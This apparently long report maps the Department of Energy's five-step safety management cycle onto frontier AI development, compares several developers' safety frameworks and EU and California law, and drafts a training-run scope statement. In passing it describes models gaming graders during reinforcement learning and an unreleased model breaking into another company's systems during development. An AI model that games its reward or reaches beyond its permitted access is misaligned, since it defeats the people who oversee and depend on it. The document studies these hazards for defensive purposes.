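# Safety management systems for frontier AI developers

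## The five-step safety cycle and how frontier models are developed

A safety management system is an organisation's ongoing process for finding the hazards in its work, controlling them, checking the controls and learning from the results. Aircraft makers, navies, nuclear sites and chemical laboratories run such systems. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train and deploy the most capable general-purpose models, usually have only a frontier safety framework, a published policy on how the company assesses and limits severe risks from its models. A full safety management system would cover more of the company's daily work, because training and testing a model can do harm long before its public release.

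A safety management system is how an organisation decides which safety rules its work needs, who must act on a bad test result, and whether last month's result still holds after the work has changed. It is broader than a rule, which settles one matter in advance (nobody works alone in the laboratory at night, or no model in training may reach the internet), or a test, which answers one question about one object on one day. *Implementing a Safety Management System in Design, Manufacturing and Maintenance Organizations* (2025), from the aerospace trade bodies AIA, AIA-B, AIA-C, ASD and GAMA, describes it as essentially a decision-making system based on collected and analysed information, and warns against adding it as an extra layer on top of existing management. The National Research Council's *Prudent Practices in the Laboratory* (2011) defines a management system more generally, as the set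 of elements an organisation uses to set its policy and objectives and then to carry them out, review them and improve them.

### Hazard, risk, control and residual risk

Every safety management system uses the same four terms, and one AI example can illustrate them all. Suppose a developer is training a model to write software. During training, the model runs commands inside a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be isolated from other systems, but an engineer has left its internet connection open.

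The open connection is a **hazard**, which is a source or state of a system that can lead to a loss. A loss is an outcome that the organisation or society treats as unacceptable. Here the loss might be a break-in at another company's servers. The connection is a hazard even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

**Risk** combines how likely the loss is with how bad it would be. The same open connection carries little risk with a model that can barely write a working loop, but a great deal with one that can find unknown flaws in other people's software.

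A **hazard control** is any measure that removes a hazard, makes harm less likely, or limits the harm. The engineer can cut the connection, route it through a filter that allows only approved sites, or install an alarm that halts the run when the model contacts an unfamiliar address.

**Residual risk** is the risk that remains once the controls are in place. If the filter still lets the model download software packages from a public repository, the model might escape through it. Somebody has to decide whether to accept that risk.

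### Where the cycle came from

The US Department of Energy (DOE) owns national laboratories and nuclear weapons plants, and contractors run most of them. Its safety management system, Integrated Safety Management (ISM), grew out of a complaint that safety there had become fragmented. DiNunno (1997), a member of the board that made the complaint, recounts this history in *Integrated Safety Management*. In the early decades, safety practice came from contractors such as Dupont at Savannah River and Union Carbide at Oak Ridge. Dupont already routinely identified which systems mattered to safety and the limits within which they had to operate. From 1969, Congress passed a series of environmental and workplace statutes, and the government organised its safety administration to match them.

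DiNunno most harshly criticizes a change that federal administrators made in the 1970s, when they split the planning of hazardous work between one group that engineered the process and another that evaluated its safety. They had a reasonable motive, since plans drawn up by people devoted to the mission had often failed to provide adequate protection. But the split left the designers of the work without responsibility for its hazards. An AI company creates the same split when one team trains a model and hands it to another team for safety testing.

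The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), a federal body that has advised the Secretary of Energy since 1989, first tried to improve matters through standards. In 1990 it asked DOE to identify the standards that applied to each facility and determine how far contractors followed them. DOE then made contractors justify in writing every requirement they judged inapplicable, which the Board later conceded had reportedly taken more effort than it was worth. In October 1995 the Board replaced that approach with Recommendation 95-2, published as DNFSB's *Safety Management* (1995). The Board asked DOE to build controls into the planning and execution of every major hazardous activity, require safety plans whose depth matched the risk, and make conformance a term of the contract. It also told DOE to acquire the expertise to judge the plans, having noticed that some of the offices responsible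 for approving them might lack qualified people.

DOE and the Board agreed on five basic functions in an April 1996 implementation plan, and DOE adopted the scheme as policy that October. The policy, as DOE quotes it, required DOE and its contractors to make safety part of how they manage, plan and carry out their work at every level of the organisation.

The policy binds the laboratories through their contracts. The standard clause, *Integration of Environment, Safety, and Health Into Work Planning and Execution* (2000), requires a contractor to run its work under a documented system that covers the five steps, and to submit the documentation to DOE for approval. Each year the contractor must update its safety objectives and performance measures, submit them for approval, and set aside the resources to meet them. If the contractor causes substantial harm or imminent danger, or fails to resolve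 a breach, DOE's contracting officer may stop the work in whole or in part, and the contractor cannot claim extra time or money for the stoppage. Subcontracts for complex or hazardous work on site must carry much the same terms. Frontier developers have no customer that owns the site, approves the safety system and can stop the work.

DOE's *Integrated Safety Management Policy* (2011) replaced the 1996 policy and four others with a single three-page text. The original version only encouraged "a questioning attitude" among employees. In January 2018, DOE amended it to ask organisations to establish an environment in which staff can raise safety concerns without fear of retaliation. The Board had closed its recommendation in 2006, when DNFSB (2006) pointed to new DOE documents intended to "reinvigorate" the system, a word that implies some slackening in the first ten years.

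DOE is rewriting many of its directives. Berkeley Lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026) reports that a first phase, released by August 2026, revised or cancelled about 58 of them, and the laboratory says DOE remains committed to integrated safety management (ISM). At least one contract supports this, since Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract Appendix I Section J9*, a list with changes dated 18 August 2026, still includes the order that puts ISM into effect.

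### The five functions and the seven principles

DOE's five core functions, slightly compressed, are these:

1. **Define the scope of work.** Managers translate the mission into tasks, set expectations, rank the tasks and allocate resources.
2. **Analyse the hazards.** They identify the hazards that go with the work, analyse them and sort them into categories.
3. **Develop and implement hazard controls.** They agree on the standards that apply, choose controls, put them in place and fix what DOE calls the "safety envelope". A more general name is the operating envelope: the range of conditions that the hazard analysis has covered and within which people may work.
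4. **Perform work within controls.** They confirm that everything is ready, and only then does the work go ahead.
5. **Provide feedback and continuous improvement.** They gather information on whether the controls were adequate and use it to plan the next round.

The five steps form a continuous cycle, and DOE expects the rigour of each pass to suit the type of work and its hazards. Safety engineers call this the graded approach. Changing a light bulb goes through the same five steps as handling plutonium, but it may take a minute's thought rather than months of analysis.

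The seven guiding principles concern the people and the terms on which they work:

1. **Line management responsibility for safety.** The managers who direct the work answer for protecting workers, the public and the environment.
2. **Clear roles and responsibilities.** Lines of authority for safety are unambiguous at every level, contractors included.
3. **Competence commensurate with responsibilities.** People have the experience, knowledge and skills that their duties demand.
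4. **Balanced priorities.** Managers allocate resources to safety as well as to the programme and its operations, and treat protection as a priority whenever they plan or perform work.
5. **Identification of safety standards and requirements.** Before work starts, the parties evaluate its hazards and agree on a set of standards that will give adequate assurance of protection.
6. **Hazard controls tailored to the work being performed.** Both engineering controls (a guard, a cut-out) and administrative ones (a procedure, a limit on working hours) fit the particular job.
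7. **Operations authorization.** The parties settle in advance the conditions for starting the work and for carrying it on.

Line responsibility makes the manager who wants the result responsible for the hazard as well, which ends the division that DiNunno deplored. Operations authorization is equally demanding because work requires explicit approval on stated conditions, and a team cannot treat a lack of objections as permission.

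### One laboratory job, step by step

Research chemistry is a reasonable example of the cycle in use, because its jobs are small and change often. Mattox, Pham and colleagues (2023) observe that laboratory synthesis typically lacks the preplanned hazard responses of production-scale industry, and that national laboratories, like universities, work with inexperienced students. They describe a form that researchers at the Molecular Foundry, a DOE research facility, use to work through the ISM process for a chemical synthesis.

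For example, a chemist might want to heat two reagents for four hours in toluene, a flammable solvent, at its boiling point of about 111 °C. She defines the work by writing down the quantities (100 millilitres of solvent), the glassware, the temperature, the duration, the place and who will be there. She analyses the hazards by noting that toluene vapour can catch fire and is harmful to breathe, that pressure would build up in a sealed flask, and that the solvent will boil away if the cooling water fails.

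To control the hazards, she first asks whether a safer solvent or a lower temperature would work. If neither will, she plans to work in a fume hood, keep the apparatus vented, use a heater that cuts out above a set temperature, wear goggles and gloves, and stay in the room. Her supervisor agrees to the plan. Just before starting, the people involved meet at the bench. Following the routine on Berkeley Lab's *ISM* page, they check the protective equipment, check that long hair is tied back, and go through the work plan, its hazards and controls, what could go wrong, and what to do if it does.

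She then does only the work the plan covers. If at noon she decides that a whole litre would be more useful, she stops and goes back to the analysis, because ten times the solvent is outside the operating envelope. It would fuel a larger fire and might require a different hood. If the job runs as planned except that the heater overshoots by ten degrees before settling, nobody is hurt, but she still has feedback for the next cycle. She records the overshoot, and the next plan prescribes slower heating and a lower cut-out.

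The process involves little paperwork, and a good form does not prove that anyone follows it. Berkeley Lab's *Joint DOE/LBNL ISM Assessment 2025* therefore concentrates on the fourth function, examining what researchers know about their work, its hazards and controls, and their authorisation to do it.

### Aviation and ISO 31000

Other industries divide safety management differently. In Annex 19 to its founding convention, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air transport, divides a safety management system into four parts: safety policy and objectives, safety risk management, safety assurance, and safety promotion. Under ISO 31000, the international guideline on managing risk of any kind, an organisation defines its scope, context and criteria, assesses its risks, treats them, and monitors and reviews the outcome. It communicates with those affected and keeps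 records throughout.

| ISM step | Nearest part of an aviation system | Nearest part of the ISO 31000 process |
|---|---|---|
| Define the work | Safety policy and objectives, in part | Scope, context and criteria |
| Analyse the hazards | Safety risk management: hazard identification and risk assessment | Risk assessment |
| Set controls | Safety risk management: mitigation | Risk treatment |
| Work within the controls | No separate part; safety assurance monitors performance | No separate stage |
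| Feed back and improve | Safety assurance | Monitoring and review |

All three run in a loop from understanding the work, through controlling it, to correcting the controls. Only ISM makes performing the work, including getting permission to begin, a separate step (fourth row). DOE's *Benchmarking the Department of Energy Integrated Safety Management System* (2024) supports this. DOE staff compared ISM with the systems of five federal agencies, four governing bodies and two consensus standards. The summary reports that ISM's functions and principles were evident in every one, but the detailed discussion notes that operations authorization was not obvious in the other agencies' systems.

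The comparison also showed gaps in DOE's approach. All five agencies (the Army, the Navy, the Marine Corps, NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration) had formal risk management and looked for hazards in whole systems, whereas under ISM, DOE looks for hazards in single activities. Four of the five specified who may accept a risk. The two consensus standards covered management of change, the procedure for deciding whether altered work needs a new hazard analysis. DOE's ISM guide covers it too, but its ISM policy and order do not.

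These findings warrant some caution. The review relied on documents, used three staff over five months, and included no interviews at the other organisations. The reviewers acknowledge that their method cannot show how much the differences matter. They also made at least one mistake, claiming that the ISM policy does not discuss a work environment in which employees can raise concerns, when the 2018 text does. Still, anyone who adopts the cycle would do well to add the missing pieces from aviation.

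The aerospace bodies note that a firm that designs or builds aircraft contributes to safety mainly through the product it delivers, while an airline contributes through its operations. A frontier developer is in both positions because it delivers a model to others and also runs that model internally, often earlier and with fewer restrictions.

### How a frontier model is made

Nobody appears to have published an application of DOE's scheme to a frontier developer. The closest work is *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which draws on aviation and nuclear practice generally. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still describes the use of established risk management in this field as comparatively limited. Without a record of the cycle making AI development safer, a comparison between ISM and an AI company can only show whether each step has a counterpart in the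 company's work and what the step would require there.

That work begins with **pretraining**. Engineers train a neural network to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of documents. The network has a vast number of adjustable values, called weights. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm compares them with the real text and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. (Machine-learning engineers call this error the "loss", a term with an unrelated meaning in safety work.) A large training run uses many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The resulting model has broad knowledge but no consistent way of behaving.

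Engineers periodically save a **checkpoint** during a training run, which is a copy of the model's weights at that point. They need checkpoints to recover from hardware failures, but each one is also a working model that staff can test, use or train further for a different purpose, and that a thief can steal.

Developers then shape the model's behaviour by training it on examples of good answers and adjusting it towards the responses that human or automated raters prefer. Much of the later effort goes into **reinforcement learning with tools**. The developer gives the model a task, such as repairing a faulty program, and software like a command line or web browser. The model makes many attempts, a grader (usually a program) scores them, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. The model therefore acts on computer systems while it is still in training. Because the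 score is only a proxy for what the developer wants, the model can also learn to earn high scores in unintended ways, such as tampering with the grader instead of repairing the program.

Throughout this process, staff and outside testers run **evaluations** to measure what a checkpoint can do, including whether it could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and how it behaves under pressure. Some evaluations are themselves hazardous, since testing whether a model can break into computers requires letting it try.

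**Internal deployment** often begins before the public hears of a model. The developer's employees and automated systems use the model to write code, run experiments, analyse data and grade other models. It may have access to company systems that customers' copies would not. **Release** follows, as a product, a service that other programmers can build on, or downloadable weights. A company can withdraw or restrict a service, but it cannot recall weights that others have copied. After release, developers continue to add tools and safeguards and to replace one version with the next.

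Development is much less orderly than this sequence suggests. Before committing to a large run, researchers train many smaller models to choose the data and settings and to forecast how performance will grow with scale. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* recommends also doing risk work in this period to reduce the burden later. Experiments continue after the large run starts. Teams branch new runs from a single checkpoint, each with its own data, tasks, tools and scoring, and change settings midway when results disappoint. One team may be evaluating a checkpoint while another uses it as a coding assistant and others use it to start training runs whose results nobody has seen yet.

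## Comparing an existing framework with the cycle

A developer building a safety management system usually has a frontier safety framework already, so it begins with a gap analysis. For each step of the cycle, it looks for a clause in the framework that requires the company to carry out that step, and notes which work the clause covers and when it takes effect. A clause saying the company "may consider" a measure counts as a gap, because the company can skip the measure without violating the framework.

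### How a frontier safety framework works

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, says in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that it introduced the idea of a frontier safety framework in 2023. Anthropic adopted the first one that September. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) counted twelve companies that had published such a framework.

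A framework consists mainly of if-then rules. The company chooses a few severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, and for each it describes a **capability threshold**, a level of model ability that requires stronger safeguards. Staff run evaluations to find out how close a model is to the threshold. If the model reaches it, the company must put the safeguards in place before it takes the next step, usually release.

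One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic effect. For these models, Anthropic commits to maintaining several protections. Separate models called classifiers screen for dangerous content, and only trusted users get exemptions. Testers search for jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safeguards, and security controls protect the model's weights from theft.

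The frameworks rely heavily on evaluations, which can miss an ability if testers give the model poor tools or too little computing time. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what users may later get the model to do. OpenAI has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "alert thresholds" meant to trip before a model reaches the level of real concern.

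All these thresholds describe what a model can do, whereas the hazard analysis in DOE's cycle covers anything about a job that could cause a loss. An internet connection left open in a training sandbox would not cross any threshold, because it is a fault in the workplace, not a capability of the model. The developer would have to catch it through its security controls, which at OpenAI include sandboxes that restrict outgoing connections by default.

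### What three developers require of themselves

Anthropic's policy is at version 3.4, effective from 8 July 2026. Google DeepMind's is at version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union, and keeps its older Preparedness Framework for its own, sometimes stricter, approach. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) summarises the current edition.

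In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting that edition of the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that partly date from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports another reason from the same announcement, that developing and testing models inside the company becomes riskier as they grow more capable. OpenAI's *Safety* page listed no replacement among its posts from 7 October to 9 November.

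| Step | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Define the work | Cover all public models in each Risk Report, plus internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those already reported | Track three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement | Cover the models that the two laws define, once deployed externally and in some cases internally | Cover frontier models in four risk domains, at various checkpoints and versions |
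| Analyse the hazards | For each threat, report the evidence on capabilities and behaviour, and the absolute risk that remains | Determine whether a model has reached the High or Critical level, and write a Capabilities Report | Identify systemic risks, model how they could arise, and place the model in a risk tier | Assess capabilities before a new model's first external deployment, and again after a material change |
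| Set controls | Maintain or improve the existing protections against chemical and biological weapons; set public goals for other safeguards | Have sufficient safeguards before deployment at High, and during development as well at Critical | Fit safeguards to the model's capability and its deployment; protect unreleased weights | Apply security and deployment safeguards; add a safety case at the critical levels |
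| Work within the controls | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the Risk Report and any plans that follow from it | The Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards; company leadership decides | Withhold a model whose remaining risk is too high; record why the risk is acceptable and what would undo that judgement | A governance body accepts the remaining risk before external and high-risk internal deployment |
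| Feed back and improve | Publish a Risk Report every three to six months, including departures from earlier practice | Reassess safeguards if new evidence emerges | Investigate incidents; consider every six months whether to update the model report; assess the framework yearly | Monitor models after release; review the framework at least yearly |

A safety case (last column) is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

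The firmest conditions apply to release. When a Google DeepMind model reaches a threshold for misuse, the company must show that its deployment safeguards are adequate before releasing the model to outsiders, but not before using it internally or training it further. For models that could speed up AI research or escape human control, the company must also show this before high-risk internal deployment, but not before further training. A separate condition on the security of model weights does apply to further development.

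OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during training only at the Critical level, which covers abilities that could open unprecedented routes to severe harm. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September 2026 that a model called Astra was the company's first at that level. By then, a different, unreleased OpenAI model had already broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which safeguards required only at release could not have prevented.

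### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge to pause

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy defined capability levels, matched each with required safeguards, and committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The October 2024 edition kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Under the May 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy or store a model if it was far enough below the thresholds, or if the stronger safeguards were ready.

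Anthropic withdrew the unconditional pledge in version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. It justified dropping the pledge by arguing that the total risk to society depends on every developer, so if a careful one stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. It therefore separates what it will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to the recommendations by itself.

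Anthropic still promises to delay in two circumstances, both involving what it calls a "highly capable" model. First, if it has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Second, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards match theirs. If a careless competitor is close behind, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" a pause.

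A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also counts if AI progress has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, plausibly because of automated research, and the trend looks likely to accelerate further. Doubling means fitting two years' progress into one. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain from extra computing power and better algorithms combined, a doubled year brings an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). The promises to delay therefore apply only to models far more capable than one that could damage somebody else's computers during training.

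The competitive argument is serious, and a company that stopped alone might well achieve little. But accepting it changes the role the document can play in a safety management system. Under DOE's operations authorization, the conditions for starting a job concern that job, and poor practice at another laboratory does not justify relaxing them. As a partial check, Anthropic requires both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, to explicitly approve the Risk Report if the comparison with rivals plays a major part in a decision to proceed.

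The other two developers also take rivals' safeguards into account. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risk landscape has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, find that it doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, and remain more protective than the other company. Google DeepMind may cite a rival's weaker safeguards as a reason to think its own release adds little risk. Stelling and colleagues warn that such comparisons could weaken standards collectively. Each company could justify its decisions by pointing to the others while the total risk rose.

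### What the EU and California require

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, meaning risk large enough to affect society as a whole. A provider can demonstrate compliance by signing the Act's Code of Practice, which has a safety and security chapter for these models. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria for risk management. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that also covers internal deployment. A developer that violates its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear.

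OpenAI built its Frontier Governance Framework around these two sets of duties. Its account and that of Stelling and colleagues give the following comparison.

| Step | EU Code, safety and security chapter | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Define the work | Cover general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | Cover frontier models as the Act defines them, including their internal deployment |
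| Analyse the hazards | Identify and analyse systemic risks | Publish the company's method for assessing catastrophic risks |
| Set controls | Reduce the risks to an acceptable level and secure the model | Publish the company's method for limiting those risks |
| Work within the controls | Decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable and justify the decision in a model report | Keep to the published framework; publish a transparency report on each covered model |
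| Feed back and improve | Update the model report when its basis no longer holds; assess the framework yearly; report serious incidents | Assess the framework yearly; report critical safety incidents |

The EU Code prescribes a cycle in which a signatory assesses the risks, decides whether they are acceptable, adds safeguards if they are not, and reassesses when circumstances change. OpenAI has what amounts to a rule for management of change. It would reassess after, for example, further training that materially alters a model's capabilities, new uses or connections to company systems that materially increase the risk, or a serious incident. Even without such an event, it decides every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It can skip the update if capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if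 the model is similarly safe or safer.

SB 53 requires developers to publish a process but leaves most of its content to them. The yearly assessment makes the process somewhat cyclical, but its value is limited by the quality of the framework the company has written. Because a company can be fined for breaking its own commitments, the Act may give companies a reason to keep those commitments vague.

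### How twelve frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI published the most detailed comparison in December 2025. They scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Each of the 780 scores comes with quotations from the framework, the reasoning behind the score and suggestions for improvement.

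The results differ between versions of the paper. In the third version, overall scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The team also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 51%, the score a hypothetical company would get if it adopted the best practice among the twelve companies on every criterion.

| Component | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
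| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |

The second column is more informative than the first. Between them, the companies already do most of what the governance criteria require, and they could copy one another. Yet the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. In risk analysis, even the best practices combined score only 28%, which suggests that the methods may still need to be invented.

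Most companies scored near zero on commitments to find previously unknown risks. Their frameworks concentrate on categories chosen beforehand, such as cyberattacks and weapons, and define no process for detecting a new kind of threat. A company could therefore follow its framework perfectly and still miss a hazard outside those categories. The current edition of Google DeepMind's framework commits the company to keep assessing whether other domains pose severe risks, but it sets no method or timetable.

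All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Their thresholds often use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Safeguards against losing control of a model were also underdeveloped, and companies typically described research directions instead.

These scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. The team checked whether each commitment was present, not how good it was, and even that took some judgement. Siméon Campos, the lead author of the proposal that supplied the criteria, is also an author of the scoring study, so a low mark means that a framework falls short of a standard set by some of the same people. The study first appeared before Anthropic's 2026 rewrite and Google DeepMind's latest edition, so its marks may not hold for either. Its findings on unknown risks and risk tolerance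 still deserve weight because the frameworks' own wording supports them.

### The proposal by Campos and colleagues

In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos and colleagues propose that a developer classify known risks, search for unknown ones, and work out how each could lead to harm. The developer would then state the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity, and tie its tests and safeguards to that limit.

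The company ties its safeguards to the level of danger using two measurements. A **key risk indicator** is a proxy for the level of danger, such as a model's score on a test of hazardous skill. A **key control indicator** is a proxy for how well a safeguard works, such as the share of dangerous requests it blocks. For each level of the risk indicator, the company sets a level that the control indicator must reach.

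Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company will tolerate an expected 0.01 catastrophic attacks a year with its model's help, or about one a century. Its analysts expect 200 serious attempts a year, and tests suggest that one in 1,000 would succeed with an unguarded model. The expected number of successful attacks is then 200 × 0.001 = 0.2 a year, twenty times the tolerance, so the safeguards must stop at least 95% of the attempts. If the next model raises the success rate to one in 200, the expected number rises to 1 a year and the safeguards must stop at least 99%. If the company could demonstrate only 97%, it would have to pause development or deployment until its safeguards improved. In practice it should also require a safety margin, since dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly.

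Nobody knows how many attempts there will be, and test scores are a poor guide to real-world success, so the calculation could make a guess look precise. But it lets outsiders see and dispute the guess, and notice if the company later loosens its tolerance, which they cannot do when a company only calls a risk "acceptable".

Campos and colleagues also divide safeguards into measures that contain the model, measures that prevent its misuse, and assurance processes, which supply positive evidence of safety when the other measures are insufficient. Under governance, they want companies to specify who makes and who checks each decision. The proposal would fill many gaps in the second, third and fifth steps of DOE's cycle. But as Stelling and colleagues summarise it, the proposal has no separate component for describing work before it starts or for authorising a particular training run.

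### Well-covered and thin steps

Developers analyze hazards best when they already know the danger. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* divides its argument about misaligned models (models that pursue goals their developers did not intend) into eight numbered claims, then lists ways the argument might be wrong. Safeguards for released models are also covered in detail. Both hazard analysis and safeguards get less detail when the hazard is unfamiliar or lies in the training set-up.

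The feedback step includes many set dates. Anthropic must report its progress against a public Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that Anthropic completed one goal in October 2026, almost three months early: an internal method for finding jailbreaks that is at least as effective as its public reward programme. Learning from failures is more discretionary. OpenAI commits to finding an incident's root cause, but says only that it "may" hold a retrospective "if needed" to record the lessons.

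Existing frameworks give little detail on performing work within controls before release. Stelling and colleagues found it unclear across the industry who has the final decision or a veto. Google DeepMind's governance section is a single paragraph that names no officer or committee, and the newsletter review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* also calls the section thin. Anthropic, by contrast, names an officer who approves relevant development and deployment decisions.

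OpenAI has proposed the most direct remedy. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI returned to the subject on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on that post by IT之家, OpenAI is introducing a safety case process that requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and accepts that this will slow its releases. A binding version would give training runs something close to DOE's operations authorization.

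The frameworks cover defining the work less than any other step in the cycle. Neither Anthropic's policy, Google DeepMind's framework nor OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework requires staff to write down, before a training run, what the run is for, which tools and network access the model will have, and what change would send the plan back for review. Anthropic plans to log all its critical development work once models can automate AI research, but a log records work already under way. Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's rules on change also let them train a more capable model before analysing it. Google DeepMind checks for a material change in capability when a round of post-training is complete, and Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones. The chemist who wanted a litre of solvent, by contrast,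 had to go back to her analysis before she poured it.

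## Defining the work and deciding when it has changed

The chemist knew that a litre of solvent was outside her plan because she had written down 100 millilitres. A training team without a written scope has nothing to compare a change with, so each new tool or data set looks like a small adjustment to existing work. At Jefferson Lab, a DOE accelerator laboratory in Virginia, every job-planning tool includes a process for identifying what the work is, its schedule and its cost. Teams from several disciplines write or review the scope, workers take part in the planning, and riskier or more complex jobs get more detail.

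### Choosing the unit of work

A frontier developer must first decide what counts as one piece of work. It can choose a model, a training run, an internal use, a release or a single workload. A workload is one job on the company's computers, such as a stage of training or a batch of tests.

| Unit | What a review of it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Abilities that travel with the weights, such as skill at finding software flaws | Hazards in the surroundings, such as an open network connection or a new tool |
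| Training run | The data, tools, scoring and access that shape the model, before training begins | What staff later do with the checkpoints, and hazards that arise when several runs share equipment |
| Workload | The permissions and connections that one job really has | The combined result of many jobs, each harmless alone |
| Internal use | Who uses the model, for what, and which company systems it can reach | Harm during training or testing, and uses that staff never report |
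| Release | Misuse by outsiders, and the strength of the safeguards against it | Everything that can go wrong before release |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies mainly to deployments. It covers any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, unless an existing report on safeguards deals with the risk. That includes every frontier model the company plans to release, and any agent (a model that acts through tools) that substantially advances the frontier, even if only employees use it. If a model might pose a severe risk during development, the company picks a suitable checkpoint to assess. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides doubtful cases. Limiting reviews in this way keeps their number manageable, but a training run that seems unlikely to reach a threshold gets no review under the framework, whatever tools and network access the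 model has.

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI also made decisions about individual workloads. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for any workload that could execute code or use tools capable of reaching the internet. It later restored a more limited way to execute code and assessed each workload before letting it resume. Some training and evaluation of Astra met the new standards, but a significant number of workloads had to wait for upgraded environments, so a single decision about Astra as a whole would not have suited both groups.

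The training run is probably the best unit of work to define first, because its owner can write a scope statement before it begins, and that statement covers most of what shapes the model. The company's scheduling software can then refuse to start any job with more access than its run's statement allows. Internal uses and releases need their own scope statements, since they involve different people and systems. A record for each model can link these statements, so that someone reviewing a release can see which runs produced the weights.

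### A specimen scope statement

Here is a statement for a reinforcement learning run with tools. All the names and numbers are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Improve the model's ability to repair faulty Python programs. The run does not train the model to find or exploit security flaws. |
| Model | Start from checkpoint K-40, which scored 22% on the company's hacking test. |
| Data | Version 12 of the repair task set: 60,000 tasks, each with a grading program. No tasks from customers. |
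| Tools | A command line and a text editor inside a sandbox. No browser, no email, no access to other models, no messages between attempts. |
| Network access | None, except read-only access to an internal copy of 900 approved software packages. Security staff update the copy weekly. |
| People | One run owner, who answers for the work; four engineers, who may change settings; one security engineer on call at all hours. Only these six may use the checkpoints. |
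| Duration | Up to 21 days on 4,000 chips, or about 2 million chip-hours. |
| Limits | At most two hours and 300 commands per attempt. Test hacking ability every three days, and halt the run at a score of 40%. Halt it also if the log of network connections stops working. |
| Return for review | Before any change to the model, data, tools, network access, people or limits above, and after any result that the hazard analysis did not expect. |

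The exclusions matter as much as the permissions. If the statement did not mention a browser, an engineer might later assume that nobody had considered one and add it for convenience. The internal copy of approved packages lets the model fetch the software it needs without contacting a public repository.

The hacking limit includes a margin for increases between tests. Suppose the hazard analysis covers models that score up to 50%, and scores in comparable runs rose by no more than two percentage points a day. A checkpoint just under 40% could reach almost 46% by the next test three days later, which is still within the analysed range. With weekly tests, the score could reach almost 54%, so the halt point would have to fall to 36% (36 + 7 × 2 = 50).

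The engineers who will run the job should write the statement, with help from people who understand network security and people who know what the tests can miss. Under the graded approach, a small experiment without tools might need only a three-line statement, and one standing statement could cover a group of similar experiments.

### The operating envelope

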